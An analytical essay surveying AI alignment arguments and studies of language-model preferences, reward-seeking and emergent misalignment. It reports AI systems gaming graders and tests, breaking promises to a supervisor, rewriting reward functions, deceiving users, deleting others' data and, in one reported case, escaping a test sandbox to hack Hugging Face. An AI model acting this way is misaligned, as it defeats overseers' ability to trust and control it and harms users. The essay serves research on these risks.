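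Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that consistency still pushes agents in the direction the classical authors feared, because it acts on whatever preferences they have. For example, a robot that wants to deliver parcels but also twitches for no reason has a reason to stop twitching if it notices that this delays the parcels. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also accepts Shah's logic but holds that it misses a real connection between coherence and goals. These replies are fair, but they apply to the robot only if it already cares about parcels. Shah thought people were likely to build such a robot, and his point was that this prediction depends on facts about the builders.

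### Training on results

One such fact is how developers now train AI. They give a model a long task, such as fixing a fault in a program, and reward it if the finished program passes its tests. A model that keeps making and undoing the same change will run out of time and score badly, and training will make that behaviour rarer. Rewarding results therefore discourages the pointless cycles that Shah's construction allows, and no theorem is needed to reach that conclusion.

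This is the best argument for expecting goal-directed AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would have a single final goal. Training on thousands of tasks rewards a model for pursuing whichever goal the current task sets. A model could become extremely good at this without carrying any goal from one task to the next. It might also pick up a lasting goal of its own, depending on what training puts into it. And training only removes inconsistencies that lower the model's score, much as Omohundro's traders only exploit the ones they come across.

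### Do language models have consistent preferences?

*Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* suggests that Bostrom's book relied on expected utility maximisation partly because it was hard at the time to imagine a general AI that worked in any other way. Researchers can now measure how far language models behave like expected utility maximisers.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They put each question in both orders, to cancel out any habit of picking the first answer. They then looked for a set of utilities that would reproduce the choices. Their method gives each outcome an average utility $m$ and, to allow for some randomness, a variance $v$. When the model has to choose between outcomes 1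 and 2, the predicted probability that it picks outcome 1 is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1 - m_2}{\sqrt{v_1 + v_2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$, taken from the bell curve, turns the gap between the two utilities into a number between 0 and 1.

Larger models fitted this pattern better. If a model chose at random between each pair of outcomes, its preferences would be circular, as in the money pump, for a quarter of all triples. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples were circular. Their utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the prizes, as the theorem requires. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

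These results give Omohundro some support, since nobody programmed the models to be consistent. But one of the experiments points the other way. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o $1,000 now or a larger sum later, its choices followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's choices often do. Someone who discounts the future this way may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then switch to the $100 when the 30 days are up. A trader could exploit this inconsistency.

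The fitted utilities also vary with the model's task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, sometimes asking the question on its own and sometimes making the choice part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' ranking of 50 outcomes stayed broadly the same, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. A change of the median size would turn that ten into about four or about twenty-five.

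In a separate test, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 15 countries on qualities such as culture and democracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context, and Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result is not what one would expect if more capable models were settling on fixed values. A utility function that took the writing task into account could again fit all the answers, for the reason Shah gave, but it wouldn't be the single, stable function that Omohundro predicted.

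A consistent preference ranking may also have little influence on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-back choices, but it reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, and found that preferences inferred from those choices described the models' actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found large inconsistencies when six models put numbers on a person's preferences about flights, apartments and hotels. This is weaker evidence, because the models were estimating what someone else wanted.

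### Do failures become more systematic?

Another way to look for a hidden goal is to see whether a model keeps going wrong in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task at least 30 times and split their errors into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has bias, and one whose wrong answers are scattered has variance. One measure, called "error-incoherence", is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. A model that consistently pursues the wrong goal should have a low score.

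The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more of their error came from variance. When Hägele and colleagues compared long and short attempts at the same question, the long ones were less consistent, although about equally accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the trend. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy.

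They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the right target than at moving towards it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure of incoherence supports this less well than it might seem to, because it is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and that share can rise while variance falls. If total error falls from 10 to 2 and variance falls from 5 to 1.6, incoherence rises from 50% to 80%, even though the model has become much steadier. Models can also correct themselves by running tests and fixing what fails, and they could hardly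 finish day-long software tasks if their errors just accumulated. Bias on a science question usually reflects a mistaken belief, so a low incoherence score wouldn't have shown that a model was pursuing a goal either.

The biggest limit, which Hägele and colleagues point out themselves, is that they chose tasks where they believed the training objective matched what people wanted. Where the two don't match, they worry that a more capable model will stop making random errors but keep the systematic one, and so get steadily better at pursuing the wrong goal.

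## What changes if the goal is trained and not written down?

Classical writers thought the central difficulty was matching a machine's objective to what people want. They mostly pictured programmers trying to do this by writing a goal into the machine, which is not how developers build the leading AI systems.

### The slot and the engine

In the classical picture, a superintelligence has one part that states its goal and another that works out how to achieve whatever goal is stated. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* describes one proposed safeguard, which is to "program the AI's goal system to want what we want" before the AI becomes too powerful to control. Bostrom wrote in 2012 of designers who "engineer the goal system", and added in a footnote that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be difficult "even if we knew how to construct the intelligence part".

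If the goal is written down, the programmer has to express it in code. Bostrom's example in his 2014 book is happiness. Programming languages have no such term, and defining it through other human concepts doesn't help, because the definition has to end in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. In *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), the philosopher Steve Petersen points out that paperclips are hard to define too, and asks whether staples count, or clips only 20 nanometres long. If a paperclip must have a fair chance of holding paper, the maximiser has to leave some paper in the world and somebody to use it, which makes the maximiser much less threatening.

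Bostrom agreed that nobody could write out human values in full, and his book considers other methods, which the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 20* list. Designers might breed digital agents and select those with good values, or reward a machine for good behaviour, which is known as reinforcement learning. They might let it acquire values from experience, as people seem to, or give it a temporary goal and replace that once its concepts are good enough. The book gives reinforcement learning about two pages. According to Petersen, Bostrom objected that the reward signal would in effect be the final goal, so a clever machine would look for a short cut to the signal. A machine rewarded when its camera shows a big pile of paperclips might learn to point the camera at photographs of paperclips. So even with reinforcement learning, Bostrom expected whatever the designers rewarded to become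 the machine's final goal.

### How a language model gets its dispositions

Developers begin with a neural network whose parameters, many billions of numbers, are random. They feed it an enormous amount of text and have it predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After each batch, a program adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

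Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $L$ is small when the network gave a high probability to the text that followed. Predicting the last chapter of a detective novel is easier for a network that has learned something about motives. Training to reduce $L$ therefore produces a model with a wide knowledge of facts and human concepts, which can continue a text in the voice of a doctor, a child or a murderer.

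Next, developers train the model on examples of good answers. They also have people or another AI compare pairs of answers, and train a second network to predict which answer the judges would prefer. They then use the second network's scores as rewards to train the model further.

The last stage is training on results. The model makes many attempts at each task, and an automatic grader gives each attempt a reward $R$. In the simplest version of the method, the program then changes the parameters by

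$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The term $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The average reward is $b$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The actions in an attempt become more probable if it did better than average and less probable if it did worse. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, describes reinforcement learning as the standard way to align models with human values and improve their reasoning, but one that works only as well as the reward signal allows.

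No line of code here states the model's final goal. The code that calculates $R$ belongs to the training process, and the model can run without it. Developers write long documents about how they want a model to behave, but these affect it as training text, instructions or guidance for the graders.

### What people want, what they reward and what they get

Training separates three things that the old picture tended to merge.

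| System | What the designers want | What training rewards | What the system may come to pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agent | Collecting the coin | Collecting the coin | Running to the right |
| Cleaning robot | A clean and intact house | Removing dust | Removing dust at any cost |
| Coding model | A program that works | Passing the tests | Working programs, passed tests or the grader's approval |

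The game-playing agent comes from a real experiment in 2022, when Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. Running right and seeking the coin therefore earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles on the way. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them for the wrong goal, even though the reward in training was correct. These were simple agents, though, and the usual remedy is easy, since it only requires putting the coin somewhere else in some of the training levels.

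The classical texts were mainly about the gap between the first two columns, where designers write down something other than what they want. That gap remains when designers learn the reward from people. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that such rewards often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. The slot design has no gap between the second and third columns, because whatever the programmers write is the machine's goal. Yudkowsky did see that learning could create a gap there. In 2008 he retold a story, probably a legend, about a neural network that was supposed to recognise camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

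### The case for worrying less

In his 2020 interview, Garfinkel argued that developers can't first make a machine capable and then choose its goal. A reinforcement learner starts out acting more or less at random, when it makes little sense to say it has a goal. Feedback gradually makes it act as though it had one and makes it better at achieving it. He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's question of how to get a superintelligence to move a strawberry to a plate without blowing up the world, which starts with a superintelligence that has not yet been given a task.

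Suppose developers reward a simulated cleaning robot only for removing dust. It would throw out dusty valuables and rip open couch cushions to get at the dust inside. Nobody would want to use this robot, and its developers would notice the problem long before it became superintelligent. To make a useful robot, they would need a better way to convey what they want, such as training it on human feedback. Garfinkel concluded that research on giving AI the right goals is partly what makes AI useful. In the classical picture, this research is a separate job that must be finished before capabilities reach a dangerous level.

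Language models give this side another argument. *Superintelligence 20* describes a timing problem in Bostrom's book: an unintelligent AI may be unable to represent human values, and a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its motives. Training on text produces a model that has a fair grasp of happiness and honesty while it is still far from superintelligent, and developers then train its conduct. This resembles Bostrom's idea of replacing a temporary goal, except that the model may have no temporary goal to defend. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same notes, argued that an AI clever enough to manipulate people would need to understand their morality, and he found it hard to see why it would then be difficult to make the AI follow it. But an AI could understand morality without following it, just as a con artist understands honesty.

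Garfinkel also saw a way his own argument could fail, which he called an "unhappy valley". For example, training might be good enough to make a city-planning AI's plans look competent, but not good enough to make it aim at quite the right thing, and people might not notice because the effects of a city plan are so hard to judge. Gradual correction works on torn cushions because everyone can see them, but it is much less reassuring when developers can no longer check a model's work. Garfinkel also allowed that somebody might build a destructive machine on purpose.

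### The case for worrying more

Training searches for parameters that score well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that it might find parameters that make the model a planner with its own objective. They called such a model a mesa-optimiser. Training would keep that objective as long as it led to good scores, even if it wasn't the one the designers intended. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, though many people now use contraception. In the worst case, a mesa-optimiser would understand that it was in training and behave well to avoid being changed.

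Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point in their 2025 book, where they describe modern AI as "grown" rather than crafted. A programmer who has written a bad goal can at least read it and find the mistake, but nobody yet knows how to reliably read a final goal from the billions of numbers in a trained model.

Bostrom's 2012 paper lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence will do. People could look at the goal its designers gave it, at the human mind it was copied from, or at the instrumental reasons that almost any goal provides. Training makes the designers' goal an unreliable guide, so the pessimists rely on instrumental reasons. But the human source deserves more attention than they usually give it. Bostrom considered it only for digital copies of human brains. A language model is not such a copy, but it learns from human writing, which gives us some reason to expect its dispositions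 to be recognisable.

A trained goal that nobody chose could therefore be close to what people wanted, or wrong in a way that does little harm. Step 5 of the classical argument requires an error that outweighs all the system's other goals. Training makes such an error harder to rule out, but not necessarily likely.

### Is reward what a trained model pursues?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against the idea that a system trained with rewards will end up wanting reward. In the update rule for reinforcement learning, the reward $R$ appears only as part of a multiplier. The update strengthens whatever processing led to the action, even if the model has no information about $R$. Turner often says that reward "chisels" habits of thought into a network.

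His example is a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the robot works, its network is processing trash and cans, so each press strengthens its tendency to recognise trash and put it away. Later the robot finds out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened thoughts about doing so. Pressing it would also turn the robot into one that cares about buttons and leaves trash on the floor.

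Turner disputes the common reply that training must produce systems that seek reward because it selects for high reward. Turner argues that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training also selects for reaching red objects. If Turner is right, *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* set reinforcement learners aside for a bad reason, and Bostrom's worry about shortcuts to the reward signal rests on the same mistake.

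*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern disagreed, arguing that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target. Turner had limited his main analysis to methods like the update rule above, and he accepted that reward is the target of AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise it.

Turner has since given up one of his arguments. He had thought that a system would know nothing about reward early in training, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. In a later essay, he concedes that a language model has already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and he considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. But he separates two things that people call "reward hacking". A model that types the expected answers into a program to pass its tests has found an unintended way to do the task. A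 model that pursues the reward signal for its own sake would choose the reward over doing the task if it couldn't have both, and Turner knows of no good evidence that such a model exists. Anthropic once tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, into rewriting its own reward function. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

A team from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI has since measured how much a model's beliefs about its grader affect what it does. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. In one set, graders reward a compact way of writing loops in code and users prefer the ordinary way. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive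 Beliefs*, defines the "grader gap" as

$$\text{gap} = r_{\text{grader for}} - r_{\text{grader against}}$$

where each $r$ is the rate at which one copy writes compact loops. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader against the user.

They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's model o3 from a training run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

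| Snapshot of o3 | Documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task | Documents describe a grader that rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

These results count against the original essay's confident prediction that reward would stay a minor concern for trained models. They don't meet Turner's standard for proving him wrong, which requires a system that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task and tries to influence the reward signal itself. The late snapshot broke its promise in order to finish the task, and it didn't tamper with the grader. The test also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that wants approval to protect some other goal. And since the snapshots had no safety training, the numbers don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

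The trend is still worrying, because this fault is harder to fix than the one in the video game. There, moving the coin separates seeking the coin from running right. But a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants can earn the same reward as one that wants what its developers want, so, as Højmark and colleagues note, training may have no way to penalise it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* generalises the point. People have predicted that powerful AI will pursue reward, a mixture of habits that depend on context, or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three would produce behaviour that scores well in training, so we can't tell from good scores which one a model has.

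### Narrow training with broad effects

Developers can also shift a model's dispositions without intending to. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied code with security holes and didn't mention them. The examples contained nothing else objectionable. Yet the new model sometimes answered unrelated questions by recommending that AI enslave humanity or by giving dangerous advice. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed aims its developers did not intend and would reject. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

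The best control experiment kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. The effect disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. The effect depended on what the code implied about the kind of assistant that would write it for someone who hadn't asked for it.

Later work supports this reading. OpenAI researchers found a pattern of activity inside the misaligned models that also responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, and they could largely reverse the misalignment with a few hundred good examples. In late 2025, Anthropic researchers found that when models learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, they became more misaligned elsewhere. In 2026, Højmark and colleagues measured a related effect in a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety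 organisation, had trained to cheat. This version had an average grader gap of 86 percentage points, against 33 for the unmodified model. A second model that Redwood had trained to cheat, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less.

Emergent misalignment doesn't fit neatly with either the classical argument or Garfinkel's criticism of it. Garfinkel had suggested that small changes to a network's parameters typically produce small changes in behaviour, which is part of why gradual correction seemed feasible to him. But a modest amount of training on one narrow task changed the models' answers about nearly everything. The models also didn't acquire anything like a paperclip maximiser's goal. They came to resemble the villains in their training text, and a little more training mostly reversed the change.

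The Anthropic team also found that if developers tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise, the model still learns to cheat but becomes much less misaligned in other situations. Højmark and colleagues call this a partial fix, and cite 2026 work in which such instructions still led to undesirable behaviour elsewhere. Even so, two models can earn the same reward for the same cheating and develop different dispositions, depending on how the cheating was presented in training.

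## Would a superintelligence take its instructions literally?

Developers now train a model first and then tell it in ordinary English what to do. In the best-known stories behind the classical argument, these are a single step. Someone makes a request, the request becomes the machine's final goal, and the machine fulfils it literally, with terrible results.

### The mother, the broom and the cancer cure

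Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, asks readers to imagine that they are in a wheelchair outside a burning building and their elderly mother is trapped inside. They have an Outcome Pump, a device that uses a tiny time machine to reset time and rerun events after an unwanted outcome. It doesn't take instructions in English, so the user shows it a photo of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is farther from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and flings her body into the sky. The device also has a regret button, but it makes futures in which the user presses the button extremely unlikely, and a burning beam crushes the user before they can press it.

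Suppose an outcome $o$ would normally have probability $P(o)$, and the device resets time with probability $r(o)$ whenever that outcome occurs. The chance that the user ends up with it is then

$$P'(o) = \frac{P(o)\,(1 - r(o))}{\sum_x P(x)\,(1 - r(x))}$$

If the device resets time after 99% of heads and 1% of tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times out of 100.

The user can forbid explosions, but then the mother may fall from a window and break her neck. Each added rule prevents one disaster and leaves others that nobody thought of. Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

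One reader pointed out years later that the danger depends on how strongly the device favours some outcomes over others. Suppose firefighters have a 1 in 10 chance of carrying the mother out, and an explosion that throws her clear has a chance of 1 in a million. The explosion becomes more likely than the rescue only if the device's settings favour it by a factor of more than 100,000. A device with a mild preference for distance would usually produce the rescue by firefighters. A literal goal is dangerous mainly in combination with extreme optimisation, which also kept Bostrom's agent recounting its 32 paperclips.

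In a 2017 talk, Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used a scene from Disney's *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The goal Mickey gave the broom left out everything else he cared about, and a broom that maximises the probability of a full cauldron always has a reason to fetch more water.

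In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines somebody asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, the system has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test millions of untried compounds.

### Three different failures

These stories can illustrate at least three faults, and the dispute about them is hard to follow without separate names.

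| Failure | Does the system know what the person meant? | What does it pursue? |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | No | Its mistaken idea of the request |
| Literal maximising | Yes | The request exactly as written |
| Indifference | Yes | Something other than the request |

Rewording the request would help to distinguish a system that misunderstood it from one that takes it literally and one that is indifferent to it. Suppose Russell's user adds "without harming anyone". If the system had misunderstood, the extra words might be enough to correct it. A literal maximiser would obey them and look for another loophole, perhaps in the definition of harm. An indifferent system would cooperate only as long as doing so served its actual goal.

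Russell's system has read the entire biomedical literature, so it can hardly have misunderstood its instructions. The Outcome Pump understands nothing, so it is a poor guide to whether an intelligent machine would take its instructions literally.

### Loosemore's objection and Bensinger's reply

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, thought stories about a superintelligence taking its instructions literally were incoherent. In a 2014 paper he discussed a machine that has the goal of making people happy and therefore puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Such a machine is supposed to be clever enough to outwit humanity, yet it can't interpret a request that any child would understand. Loosemore added that it would also have to ignore billions of people protesting that this wasn't what they wanted. He argued that a system that dismissed so much evidence of its own mistake would make similar mistakes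 everywhere and would never become superintelligent.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI answered an earlier form of this objection in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He agreed that a superintelligence would know what people meant. But he argued that programmers write the AI's goal while it is still a simple program, so their poor understanding of human values would still shape its actions long after it had learned better. Telling it to adopt the right values once it can work them out wouldn't solve the problem, because the programmers would have to write that instruction in code too, before the AI could understand what they meant by it.

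The title of Bensinger's "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care" is a little misleading. His genie cares enormously about the goal in its code but not about the intention behind it, so he was defending the idea that a superintelligence would maximise its coded goal literally.

Bensinger's reply answers Loosemore's main point. The protests show the machine what people want, which it already knew, but not that it has miscalculated how to reach its own goal. But the reply works only if the programmers fix the goal before the machine understands language. If the machine learns language first, somebody can tell it to do what people mean, and it will already have a good idea of what that is.

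### Did GPT-4 make values easier to specify?

Language models learned language before any AI became superintelligent. In October 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI should therefore change its mind about part of the problem. According to Barnett, MIRI had claimed that it would be hard to specify human values, which he defined as producing a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person can. He said MIRI had also claimed that it would be hard to make an AI care about that function. Barnett thought GPT-4 had made the first problem look much easier, and he left open how hard the second would be.

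He distinguished such a function from an AI that merely understands human values, since that AI might lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions. A programmer could ask a later model of this kind whether an outcome was good and use its answer as the score.

Barnett supported his history with passages from MIRI's own work:

- In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky asked why alignment should be hard and answered with a fable about programmers who get a utility function wrong.
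- A 2016 paper by Soares warned that extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".
- In the broom talk, Soares said that most of the critical work lay in designing a good way for the machine to learn values, and in connecting the result properly to the part that acts.
- MIRI's 2017 research agenda called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions for a machine, "even for simple tasks".
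- A page that Barnett attributed to Yudkowsky imagined a function that takes a physical description of the universe and returns its true value. Having one, it added, "probably solves the whole problem".

Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of, and that the difficulty was always getting it to prefer those things. Human values are complicated, so a developer has to get something complicated into the AI's preferences, and an AI can predict those values without preferring them. He compared GPT-4's grasp of morality to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anybody could build the machine.

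Soares pointed to the abstract of his 2016 paper, where he warned that a machine clever enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He also denied that GPT-4's answers were in a form that anyone could safely give to a superintelligent optimiser. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said that if a model were trained only on text from before 1991 and asked what superintelligent machines should do, it would not come up with the indirect proposals that alignment researchers have since devised. One such proposal is to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more.

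Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language this well before it could match people at science. But he didn't see how this solved a major part of the problem, because people can already make human-level moral judgements. As one of the replies put it, a programmer could also write "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good", and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Bensinger explained that the broom example showed how hard it is to find any ranking of outcomes that a machine can maximise without serious side effects, even for a small job, and that the broom was never supposed to be bad at English.

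### Who was right about the history?

All three replied at least partly as if Barnett had accused MIRI of thinking that AI wouldn't understand human values, though he had explicitly said he wasn't claiming this. He later admitted that his careless wording had made the misreading likely. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of his 2007 essay, in which he insisted that its example isn't about AI.

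That is hard to reconcile with how people used the example. Yudkowsky linked to it in another essay from 2007 while describing people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI". A 2012 retelling, *Value is complex and fragile*, recommends the Outcome Pump as a more accurate picture of advanced AI than a super-butler, and warns that a mind with a different architecture "won't share our common sense".

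Still, Yudkowsky wrote in the original essay that a safe genie has to share the values behind the wish. The 2017 agenda supports both sides. It describes writing out intentions as close to impossible, and it warns that a system able to work out the intended goals might not pursue them. The fairest reading is that MIRI expected trouble both with specifying values and with making an AI care about them. A later review of Barnett's post suggests why the two problems were easy to conflate. Around 2007, people expected that only a superintelligence could state human values in a convenient form, and that by the time one existed, it would be too late to ask it.

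### What remains in dispute

The more important disagreement is about whether a good specification helps. Barnett thought there was a better than even chance that developers could build a safe human-level AI by having one model judge outcomes and training another on its verdicts. His plan depends on someone finding a way to make the second model pursue what the judge, when working normally, would approve of. Critics answered that finding one is most of the difficulty. For example, the second model might find harmful text that the judge happens to score highly. Some also thought that ordinary human judgement was too low a standard for a system with so much power.

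Bensinger argued that training corrects beliefs more reliably than goals. An AI with false beliefs about economics will make bad predictions and lose points. An AI that wants to calculate digits of pi, but knows that its trainers want something else, can give them what they want without losing points. One reader objected that developers decide what loses points, so they can penalise cruelty just as they penalise bad arithmetic. That works for cruelty they can see, but not for an AI that behaves well because it has guessed what the grader wants. The results from OpenAI's o3 give some reason to worry about that.

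In a review of his own post a year later, Barnett restated its main idea more simply. Around 2015, people commonly imagined giving an AI a goal, perhaps in plain English, and watching it follow the words to a disastrous extreme. Language models usually do what the user meant, and Barnett stressed that this is true of how they behave as well as what they understand.

Gwern gives a harmless counterexample, in which ChatGPT followed a habit instead of the literal words of a request. Every week for about a year, he asked it for a poem that didn't rhyme, and every poem rhymed. It could explain what rhyme was and identify the words that rhymed. An older, much weaker model without the same training on human feedback did the task easily, so that training probably caused the failure.

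Barnett allowed that MIRI could defend its prediction by saying that AIs start taking requests too literally only when they are much more capable than GPT-4. Models have since become far more capable, and they still don't take a request to fill a cauldron so literally that they flood the room. A superintelligence might behave differently, but anyone who claims it would now has to give a separate reason.

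### Asking a model about the cancer cure

Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o. He told it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused, on the grounds that the point of a cure was to save lives and reduce suffering. Thorstad concludes that we can't simply assume a superintelligence would need to be given its goals as crude, hard-coded instructions.

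The exchange is good evidence against misunderstanding but weak evidence about anything else. Thorstad named the terrible plan himself, which made it easy to refuse, and GPT-4o had no laboratory and nothing to gain. An agent that finds a bad shortcut on its own, halfway through a difficult job, faces a much harder test.

The literal goal that Russell feared is found in the reward used during training, rather than in the prompt. A user's request is one of many inputs to a trained model, whereas the reward is applied exactly as specified. Thorstad himself mentions an agent that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. An automatic grader that runs tests on a program works much like the Outcome Pump. It favours any program that passes, including one that cheats, regardless of what anyone meant. So a model that interprets English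 sensibly can still learn bad habits from this kind of grader.

### Understanding a request and ignoring it

Such habits are common in current AI agents. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security startup Gray Swan, includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating covers tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). One agent asked to free up shared storage space deleted something another team was still using, much like what the broom did.

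Among the 20 models, the cheating rate ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the most capable models available, so capable models don't have to cheat often. But users can't assume that a model with a good command of English will do the job honestly.

These rates don't show whether an agent knew it was doing something wrong. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came closer to testing that in 2026, when it looked for models that broke the explicit rules of cybersecurity tests without being prompted to cheat. Some plainly knew the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules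 and made exceptions. Clearer instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models increasingly stern orders not to cheat on security exercises, and the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%.

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents went much further, breaking out of a controlled test environment and hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Like the broom, they caused trouble far outside their assigned job, but their behavior was more like looking for a way to make the cauldron seem full than like filling it.

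Some agents also deceive their users. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* catalogues cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. When it had 44 entries, 25 of them involved both overstepping the task and some deception. Deceiving the user suggests that an agent has at least some idea of what the user would object to.

An agent's willingness to cheat also depends on what it has seen other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told groups of agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see any teammates' work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate get away with cheating, 94% did. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen a cheat accepted earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. A literal maximiser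 might copy a trick it hadn't thought of, but it wouldn't need an example to make it willing. Vaid's agents may have learned a method, a norm or both. Most of them copied cheats even when the record showed that the cheats had been rejected, which suggests that they weren't mainly learning that cheating was permitted.

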